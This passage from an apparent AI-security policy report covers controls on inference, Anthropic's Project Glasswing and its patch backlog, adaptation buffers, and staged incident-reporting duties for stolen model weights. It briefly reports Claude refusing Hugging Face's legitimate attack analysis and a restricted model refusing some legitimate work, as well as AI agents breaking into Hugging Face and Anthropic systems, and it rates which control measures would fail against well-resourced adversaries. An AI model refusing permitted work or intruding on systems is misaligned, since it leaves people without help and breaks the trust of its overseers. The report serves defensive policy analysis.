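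Ansari rated each mechanism from "currently deployable" to "speculative", mainly from the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He rated fifteen as currently deployable, meaning that at least one major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production. This is a low bar, because providers often sell these features for billing or customer convenience, and the rating is little evidence of whether they would withstand someone trying to get round them. Two more could follow in two or three years. One of these is attested inference, which the chips support but none of the four companies offers through its model service. Two need five to ten years of research, and one, metering the energy that each request uses, is speculative.

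He then asked how each mechanism would fare against different opponents. He distinguished four roles (the developer, the deployer who runs the service, the user and the person who fine-tunes the model) at three levels of capability, which makes 240 judgements in all. This is how many of the twenty he judged adequate against users and deployers:

| Opponent's capability | Opponent is a user of someone else's service | Opponent runs the model himself |
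|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A thief with stolen weights belongs in the right-hand column, which covers a capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. The rating for request limits looks generous. He argues that even a state must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but an intelligence agency with its own data centre may not want commercial scale.

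The taxonomy has had little independent checking. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater rated the other two, signed actions and monitoring of a model's written reasoning, one step lower. With those lower ratings, thirteen mechanisms would count as deployable instead of fifteen.

Ansari reports the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This version of the statistic counts a near miss as partial agreement. The plain version gives only 0.53, and with seven items either figure could easily have been quite different. Ansari acknowledges this and does not rely on the number. The check also covered only the readiness ratings, so the judgements about opponents rest on one person's reading of the evidence. These limits affect the finding about states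 less than the others, because it follows from the fact that a state running the model on its own machines never touches the systems that contain most of the controls.

### OpenAI's blueprint for inference providers

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI proposed, in its cybersecurity policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the law should cover inference as well as training. The blueprint defines inference providers as services that host and run AI models. It calls on governments to require these providers, leading developers, organisations that offer models to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

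The October break-ins at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached customers' unfinished models, support the proposal for a security duty on hosts. Such a duty would make weights harder to steal from a company like Fireworks, but a host with perfectly secure machines could still rent them to someone who had stolen weights elsewhere. To limit the scale at which stolen weights are deployed, a law would also have to require hosts to check large customers.

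OpenAI has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors. Because anyone may run an open-weight model, hosts compete mainly on price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these hosts, and says that their competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. OpenAI has to compete with those prices. If compliance cost every host $2 million a year, it would barely affect OpenAI but might force a small host to close.

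Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the industry's safety views are sincere, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. These concerns don't make a security duty a bad idea. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large firms by making the duty grow with the number of chips a host runs, and this would also match the duty more closely to the risk.

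### What the controls cost lawful users

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against broad customer checks but accepts them for narrow purposes such as early access to the most advanced systems. It objects to wider duties because nobody can say clearly which uses are risky. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, which is an easy rule to apply, but no such line separates dangerous hacking from routine security work. Cato expects the government to cover too much, and companies to avoid security work so that they aren't monitored.

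The objection is strong against rules about what customers ask. A rule about how many chips someone rents is more like the $10,000 threshold, since a provider can apply it without reading any requests. It would miss small dangerous uses and catch large innocent ones, but most people who use AI would never come near the limit. Cato also wants governments to try heavier penalties and better-funded investigators first. Those would help against criminals at home but would do less to deter a thief abroad.

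Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws allow it. A provider that collects passports, ownership records and logs of customers' requests also creates another confidential store for intruders to target. Intruders have accessed billing records at Fireworks and customer contact details at Anthropic. A law that assumes records will leak would require providers to keep the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, and to delete the rest quickly.

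Strict rules for large providers could also push inference onto many small machines. Gomes mentions Ollama and LM Studio, programs that let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. Ansari adds networks that split a request among computers in several countries, so no operator holds the whole model.

Splitting a large model across many home computers makes it slow. The 500-gigabyte model from the earlier estimates would need at least 21 home computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. If each hop took 30 milliseconds, a token would take about 0.6 seconds, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than 17 hours. Three data-centre chips could produce the same answer in about two hours. The network could work on many answers at once, so a group willing to wait could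 still get a lot done, but its members would have to trust one another with the stolen model.

People who use open-weight models lawfully could bear the heaviest burden. These models are cheaper and easier to adapt, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack. If cloud companies became liable for every model their customers ran, cautious companies would refuse to run unfamiliar ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Its opposition is notable because it competes with open models and would gain from a ban, whereas Nvidia sells chips to the people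 who run them.

Countries with few chips would lose most from controls on inference. Gomes cites a study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offer the kind of chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open model on an ordinary server may be the only alternative to sending data abroad. Gomes argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative would drive their users to smugglers, offshore hosts and unofficial copies, where regulators see less than they do now. His evidence is mostly about chip smuggling and employees who use banned AI tools at work, so it is better support for the claim that users would move than for any estimate of how many.

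A high threshold would spare most legitimate users. It would have to be based on chips or computing power rather than the type of model, because a law aimed at open-weight models would burden them and miss a thief running a stolen closed model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Only the first kind would come near a limit on rented chips.

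## Project Glasswing and the head start for defenders

Limiting chips slows down someone who misuses a model, but it doesn't fix the software they attack. In 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to get that software repaired first. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to organisations that maintain important software and withheld it from the general public. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and thought they might release them without safeguards. Flaws repaired before then would stay fixed even after the ability spread and restricting access no longer worked.

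### Who got access

Anthropic announced the plan on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. Anthropic did not plan a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

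Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. On 6 October, almost six months after the launch, Anthropic moved the existing partners into a three-tier programme that any qualifying security professional can apply to join. R&D World (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited one of its models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to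 approved security partners.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the clearest record of repairs. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reported that Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's later account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

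An attacker usually couldn't take over a computer with just one of the 180 high-severity flaws. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers, and getting out usually requires combining several flaws. Mozilla normally assumes an attacker could use a flaw if it makes the program crash in certain ways. It doesn't check, and spends the time saved on finding and fixing more flaws.

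Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reports that Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of millions of internet applications, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives no total, but says the company scanned more than fifty code repositories and fixed the confirmed flaws "where action was needed". Anthropic also reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but did not say how many of those they had fixed.

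Anthropic has published figures for both in open-source software, because it scans that software itself. The Decoder reproduced the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures on its disclosure dashboard. The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
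| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported nothing more. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the flaws are minor and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some will be false alarms.

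Still, repair is much slower than discovery. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. It also had thousands of confirmed flaws it had not yet reported, a backlog it attributed to limited capacity.

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and counted 202 as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells a service that ranks flaws by urgency, so it benefits if customers distrust long unranked lists, but anyone can check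 Garrity's counts against the ledger.

The list of unrepaired flaws could also leak. Anthropic, six outside security firms and the maintainers hold the details of thousands of weaknesses in software that much of the world uses. Until a report goes out, Anthropic publishes only the date and a hash of each finding, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw. In October Cathedral's agents reached some of Anthropic's business systems, but nobody has suggested that they saw the list. If it leaked, the only remedy would be to patch every flaw quickly, which the maintainers have not managed to do even without a leak.

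### Toner's adaptation buffers

Project Glasswing tries to use a period that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the limited time between when developers can see what a capability will let attackers do and when almost anyone can have it. She thinks governments and companies should spend this time preparing, since they cannot permanently stop the capability from spreading.

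Toner's argument depends on a difference between two policy goals. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching the largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. Keeping one particular ability away from terrorists, such as the ability to help a beginner hack a power grid, is harder because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, so that inspectors begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone who owns a large plot of land.

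Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. In cybersecurity, preparation could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She says she is no expert in cybersecurity and offers these only as a sketch. Glasswing does well at building defensive tools, but it has done less for small operators, and recovery planning is outside its scope.

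Bernardi and colleagues had made a related proposal a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They saw most existing policy as trying to change what AI systems can do, and urged governments, companies and researchers to work on adaptation as well. They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt. Toner mainly adds a deadline. Bernardi and colleagues treat better preparation as always welcome, whereas Toner's buffer implies that a measure that takes three years does nothing about a risk that arrives in six months, though it may help with later ones.

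### How long the buffer lasts

One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since anyone can run an open-weight model without supervision. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability; its earlier estimate was three months. For hacking, the best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

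With a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Andrew Strait of AISI gave a similar figure, five to seven months, in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

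Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, expected a slightly longer wait, telling Gallagher, Manson and Robertson at the end of July that there would be "a Chinese Mythos by the end of the year or first quarter next year". The strongest published check so far is a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, but it trailed far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking and could not complete the hardest stages of turning a flaw into an attack. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

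Remler's forecast has therefore not come true on this evidence, but it can't count as wrong before the end of March 2027. The American models in the test may have been newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, which would exaggerate the gap. A Chinese company or agency could also have a better model that outsiders haven't tested. If the result holds, the average lag understated how long open models would take to match Mythos Preview, probably because an average mixes easy abilities with hard ones. Cloudflare found that other leading models spotted many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Open models may well catch up on finding flaws months before they catch up on using them.

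Even a four-month buffer, the short end of AISI's range, is long enough to fix a single flaw. A patch takes two weeks on average, and users usually get about 45 days to install it before the details are published, or about two months in total. The problem is the backlog of reported flaws. At the rate of May to November, open-source maintainers would patch about 400 of them in four months and about 700 in seven. Doubling the number of people who write and check patches would get about as many flaws patched as doubling the buffer, and governments could probably pay for it more easily than they could hold back open models for another half year.

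Government reviews may use up some of the defenders' head start. R&D World reports that a US order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. The framework is voluntary, and a review could catch serious problems. But rivals keep working during the review, so partners could lose up to a month of their lead.

### Who misses out on a restricted head start

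The most obvious complaint about Glasswing is that it favoured large companies. It gave some of the world's richest firms free use of a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The programme had reached about 200, at most one in 500 of them. In its defence, a repair in Firefox or Linux protects everybody who uses them, so choosing the organisations whose software the most people share is a sensible way to allocate scarce access. That approach does less for a small company whose weak point is its own neglected website, or for a hospital that runs custom software.

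Those same organisations are often the slowest to install patches. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, and warns that users may not have installed it. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so a published patch can leave slow updaters worse off for a time. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months for this reason. This secrecy is modest and reasonable because it only has to last until most people have updated.

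Cloudflare doubts that faster patching alone will be enough. It knows of more than one security team that now aims to deploy a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, although proper testing can take a day. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. It recommends designs that limit the damage from unpatched flaws, such as a filter in front of an application or barriers between its parts. This is the assume-breach approach, and a small operator could buy much of it from a supplier. Cloudflare sells such products, so its advice also serves its business.

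Every additional partner adds a way for access to leak. In April, within weeks of the launch, a small group used Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers. If, for illustration, each partner had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during the programme, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 partners and about 87 per cent with 200. Leaked access shortens defenders' lead, whereas stolen weights would permanently end their lead over the thief. Distillation could shorten the lead more gradually.

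Biological risks fit the scheme badly because nobody can patch the human immune system in an afternoon, as a programmer can patch code. Toner's list for biology includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Governments could buy masks within a few months, but a universal flu vaccine would take much longer than any buffer measured in 2026, so the slow measures have to begin well before a model can help beginners create known pathogens. Toner judged in 2025, citing OpenAI's own evaluations, that the buffer for models with this ability had already begun. Delaying access helps more here than in software, since each extra month protects people who have no other defence. OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind over such concerns in April 2026, according to R&D World.

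### The case for wide early access

People who want earlier and wider access point out that many defenders do better with an ordinary public model than maintainers do with reports from a restricted one. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. Anthropic explains that companies were repairing their own code, while the open-source reports went to volunteers. The comparison is good evidence for giving tools to people who can act on the results, but weaker evidence for a public release of Mythos Preview, which attackers could have used from the same day.

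Mozilla goes further and argues that if a machine can find every flaw in a program cheaply, defenders can find them all too, because the supply is finite. As long as skilled people can find flaws that machines miss, an attacker can spend months on one flaw while the defender has to look for all of them. Mozilla has seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher could not have found, which supports the idea that the supply will run out. But the argument depends on defenders being able to fix what the machine finds. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on the job, while much of the world's older software has nobody to do it.

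The security writer Bruce Schneier questions whether Mythos Preview was special. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he calls the project a fantastic publicity move, denies that the model finds flaws better than others, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, the restriction did little to hold attackers back and kept help from honest users. Cloudflare's experience supports him on finding flaws but contradicts him on building attacks from them, which is the ability Anthropic had most reason to restrict. According to Anthropic, AISI also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

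An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University objects to government restrictions more generally. It argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no equally scarce ingredient. This is a strong objection to a permanent legal ban, but it is weak against Glasswing because there a company chose to wait a few months before selling its own product more widely.

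The best argument for open models is that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack against it after Claude refused to help. Remler told Gallagher and colleagues that the other open models with comparable coding ability were also Chinese, and that companies and the government should widen access to AI tools for defence. A vetted programme can reduce the refusals. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of the public models but still refused some legitimate work, then agreed to the same task after an unrelated change.

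Attackers get open models as well, and nobody can withdraw one after release. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, and that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models. Toner would keep the present arrangement, in which companies hold back their newest models and open equivalents follow months later. A defender with sensitive data can then run a slightly older model privately, while vetted organisations use the newest one. Glasswing offered no way to run the newest model privately, because partners could reach Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's own service or those of its cloud partners.

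## Incident-reporting laws and duties that rise with the stage of a compromise

If a thief had copied Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the defenders in Project Glasswing would have lost their lead over him and would not have known unless Anthropic told them. No US state law required Anthropic to disclose a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. The EU's rules called for a report to a regulator, but not for a warning to Anthropic's partners or to the cloud companies that might rent chips to the thief. Lawmakers could instead write staged obligations, legal duties that start or grow when a compromise reaches a defined stage.

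### What counts as a reportable theft

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The one about weights covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers its weights have been copied therefore does not have to report the theft until it learns that the theft has killed or injured someone. It may never learn this, because it receives no logs from the stolen copy. Fraud committed with the stolen model would count only if it fell under another of the four kinds, and the one that covers financial damage applies only above $1 billion from a single incident.

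SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But copying weights is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so the deadline, read literally, does not cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury. California's older law on personal data, in force since 2003, requires a company to tell residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted data, whether or not anyone has misused it.

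New York nearly adopted a wider rule than California's. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or "escape" of weights, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. Under the eventual compromise, much of the text was replaced with similar language, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's requirement of death or bodily injury word for word. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours compared with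 California's 15 days, but in both states the clock cannot start until a compromise has caused death or bodily injury.

Illinois followed with SB 315, whose duties begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. A Senate amendment from the Illinois General Assembly has the same injury condition for stolen weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. They will also need independent audits, which might reveal a theft that a developer had missed or concealed.

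The EU treats the theft of weights as a reportable incident in itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The details are in a Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, which the Code defines to include access by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A reasonable suspicion of exfiltration is enough to require a report. Signatories have ten days to report a death, perhaps because a breach is more urgent when an intruder may still have access.

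| | Reportable loss of weights | Deadline | Recipient | Duty after the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | None; an amended report is optional |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None; an amended report is optional |
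| EU Code of Practice | Unauthorised access or copying, with or without harm | 5 days from awareness | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report |

The definitions are a weak point in the EU rule. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list stolen weights. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict. A signatory that wanted to keep a theft quiet could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred, although it would have to explain why it had signed a document that names exfiltration. Companies that have not signed, of which Meta is the best known, could argue this more easily.

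A bill in Congress would close the American gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's definition but drops the words about death and injury, so unauthorised access to weights would meet the definition by itself. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

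A federal law might replace the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broader draft by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, which includes a three-year restriction on state legislation. California and New York can each accept a federal reporting standard that is equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that follows the accepted federal standard then complies with the state one, though New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each report.

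### Duties that end with a report

A California report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain what it is doing about the incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports, may pass them to other parts of government, and from 2027 publishes an anonymised summary each year. New York's system is similar, with the first summary due in 2028. The reporting sections do not give either state's office the power to order a developer to warn anyone.

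The EU Code goes further by requiring the first report to cover what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. Later reports must add an analysis of the cause. The developer must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and reduce the remaining risk, and it must submit a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that does nothing must therefore keep reporting its inaction, which puts some pressure on it to act. But the Code leaves the choice of measures to the developer, which might sincerely conclude that no measure would help once its weights are stolen.

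The Code's reporting commitment also does not require signatories to warn the people in danger. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company whose agents had broken in, and a prompt report to Brussels would not necessarily have shortened the delay.

American law offers one route to a real duty. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to alert cloud companies within a day of a theft, California could penalise it for failing to. The law does not require any such promise, though, and lawyers will presumably advise against precise ones. A developer that has made one can also remove it by amending the framework, as long as it publishes the change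 with a justification within 30 days.

Under the other federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce. The department would then have to notify congressional leaders and committees of a serious incident, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

Incident reports are still worth having. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, and concludes that California will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. For weights, the obvious first thing to change is the injury condition. None of the three state definitions would have made the October breach at Fireworks AI reportable, since it hurt nobody and the customers' models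 were probably far too small.

### A ladder with four stages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets duties that rise with the risk from a breach. A company that loses personal data must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The illustrative ladder below applies the same idea to model weights. No legislature has proposed it in this form.

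| Stage | What starts the duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspected intrusion | Reasonable grounds to think that someone without permission reached machines that hold the weights | Within 24 hours, warn other large developers and one government agency, in confidence, how the intruder got in |
| 2. Confirmed copying | Evidence that enough data left to make a usable copy | Within 24 hours, give large cloud companies a way to recognise the model, and give selected defenders its test results for hacking and biology |
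| 3. Public posting | The weights are available for anyone to download | The same day, tell the public, publish a summary of the test results and offer defenders free use of the original model |
| 4. Observed misuse | Good evidence that someone has used the copy to do harm | Pay towards countermeasures and help investigators recognise the model's work |

The first warning goes to other developers because an intruder who has found a way into one company will often try it on the next. Those developers can use a description of the flaw or the stolen credential within hours. False alarms will be common, but each will do little harm because the warnings contain nothing about the model.

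Cloud companies are brought in at the second stage because they can help only if there is a copy to look for. Defenders also need the model's test results at that stage. If the tests show that the model is good at breaking into hospital record systems, for example, the suppliers of those systems will know what to repair first. Such results are usually withheld because they would help attackers, but this attacker already has the model and can run the tests. The results should still go only to a small group until the weights are public, because other criminals could use them to decide which stolen model to buy.

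"Enough data" has to mean enough for the smallest usable copy of the model. Brown and colleagues' compression results imply that an intruder might need to transfer only 10 to 60 gigabytes to steal a one-terabyte model. When logs are missing, because the intruder deleted them or the developer never kept any, a statute should presume that the intruder copied the weights if he had access for long enough. Otherwise a developer with poor records would have lighter duties than one with good records.

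A compromise will not always go through the stages in order. Meta's LLaMA went straight to public posting, with no intrusion to suspect beforehand. The duties therefore have to accumulate, so that a developer who first learns of a compromise from a download link must meet all the duties in the first three rows at once.

Payment is the hardest duty to justify, since the developer is itself the victim of a crime. The argument for it is that the developer profited from building something dangerous, and the thief is unlikely to be available to pay. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a charge of 0.5 per cent would be $10 million, more than twice what Anthropic gave to open-source security groups through Glasswing. But charging only the developers who report a theft would discourage reporting. Every large developer could instead pay into a common fund in advance, perhaps at lower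 rates for better security, and the fund could pay out after a theft without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

### One invented theft under the ladder and under current law

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code and loses a one-terabyte model in the spring of 2028, when all three state laws are in force.

| Day | Event | Under the ladder | Under current law |
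|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm shows that a contractor's account has been reading the weights at night | Warning to other developers and one agency by day 1 | Report to the AI Office by day 5 |
| 6 | Investigators find that 70 gigabytes left over the previous two weeks | Notice to cloud companies and defenders by day 7 | No new deadline; EU update by day 33 |
| 40 | Someone posts the weights as a torrent | Public notice the same day | No new deadline; EU update by day 61 |
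| 55 | A gang uses the copy to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies | No new duty, as nobody has made the connection | No new duty, for the same reason |
| 75 | Police tell the developer that the gang used its model | Payment and help for investigators | Reports to New York and Illinois by day 78, the EU by day 85 and California by day 90 |

New York learns of the theft 78 days after the alarm, and California up to 90 days after. If the gang is still attacking hospitals on day 75, the developer must also inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police force that has just informed the developer. If the patient had survived unharmed, the states might never have received a report. Lawyers could also dispute whether the theft "resulted in" a death that a separate gang caused weeks later with a copy from the internet.

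The AI Office knows by day 5, and on day 85 it also receives a report of the death. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the damage is irreversible, the Code's deadline drops to two days. The Office could warn cloud companies and hospitals, and a good official probably would, but the Code does not require the developer to warn them.

Under the ladder, defenders have 48 days between the notice on day 7 and the attack on day 55. A repair usually takes about two months to reach users, so a hospital that updates quickly would be safe by then and a slow one might not be. Cloud companies have 33 days to look for the thief before the torrent appears. After that, thousands of people have the file, and looking for one customer is pointless. The ladder improves the odds for those who can act on a warning, but it doesn't stop a gang that owns three suitable chips and attacks a hospital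 that never updates its software. The gang in this invented case may well be of that kind.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

No country has tried staged duties for stolen weights, so the nearest evidence comes from laws requiring disclosure of personal-data breaches. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states had copied it by 2009. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared changes in consumers' identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. This controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They found that adoption reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

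The effect is real but small, and the estimate is not very secure. Earlier drafts, with fewer years of data, put it at about 2 per cent or less. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain and few know how the thief got their details. The laws may have increased complaints, since people who receive a breach letter start checking their accounts. In that case the true reduction was larger than 6.1 per cent.

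Notification can let people protect themselves and embarrass companies into better security. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2015), Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan's study of a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax department, gives good evidence of the first effect. A large share of the people whose data was stolen signed up for fraud protection straight away, while people who only read about the breach in the news did almost nothing. This favours the ladder's direct notices to cloud companies and software suppliers over a press release, and it suggests that an annual anonymised summary will change very little.

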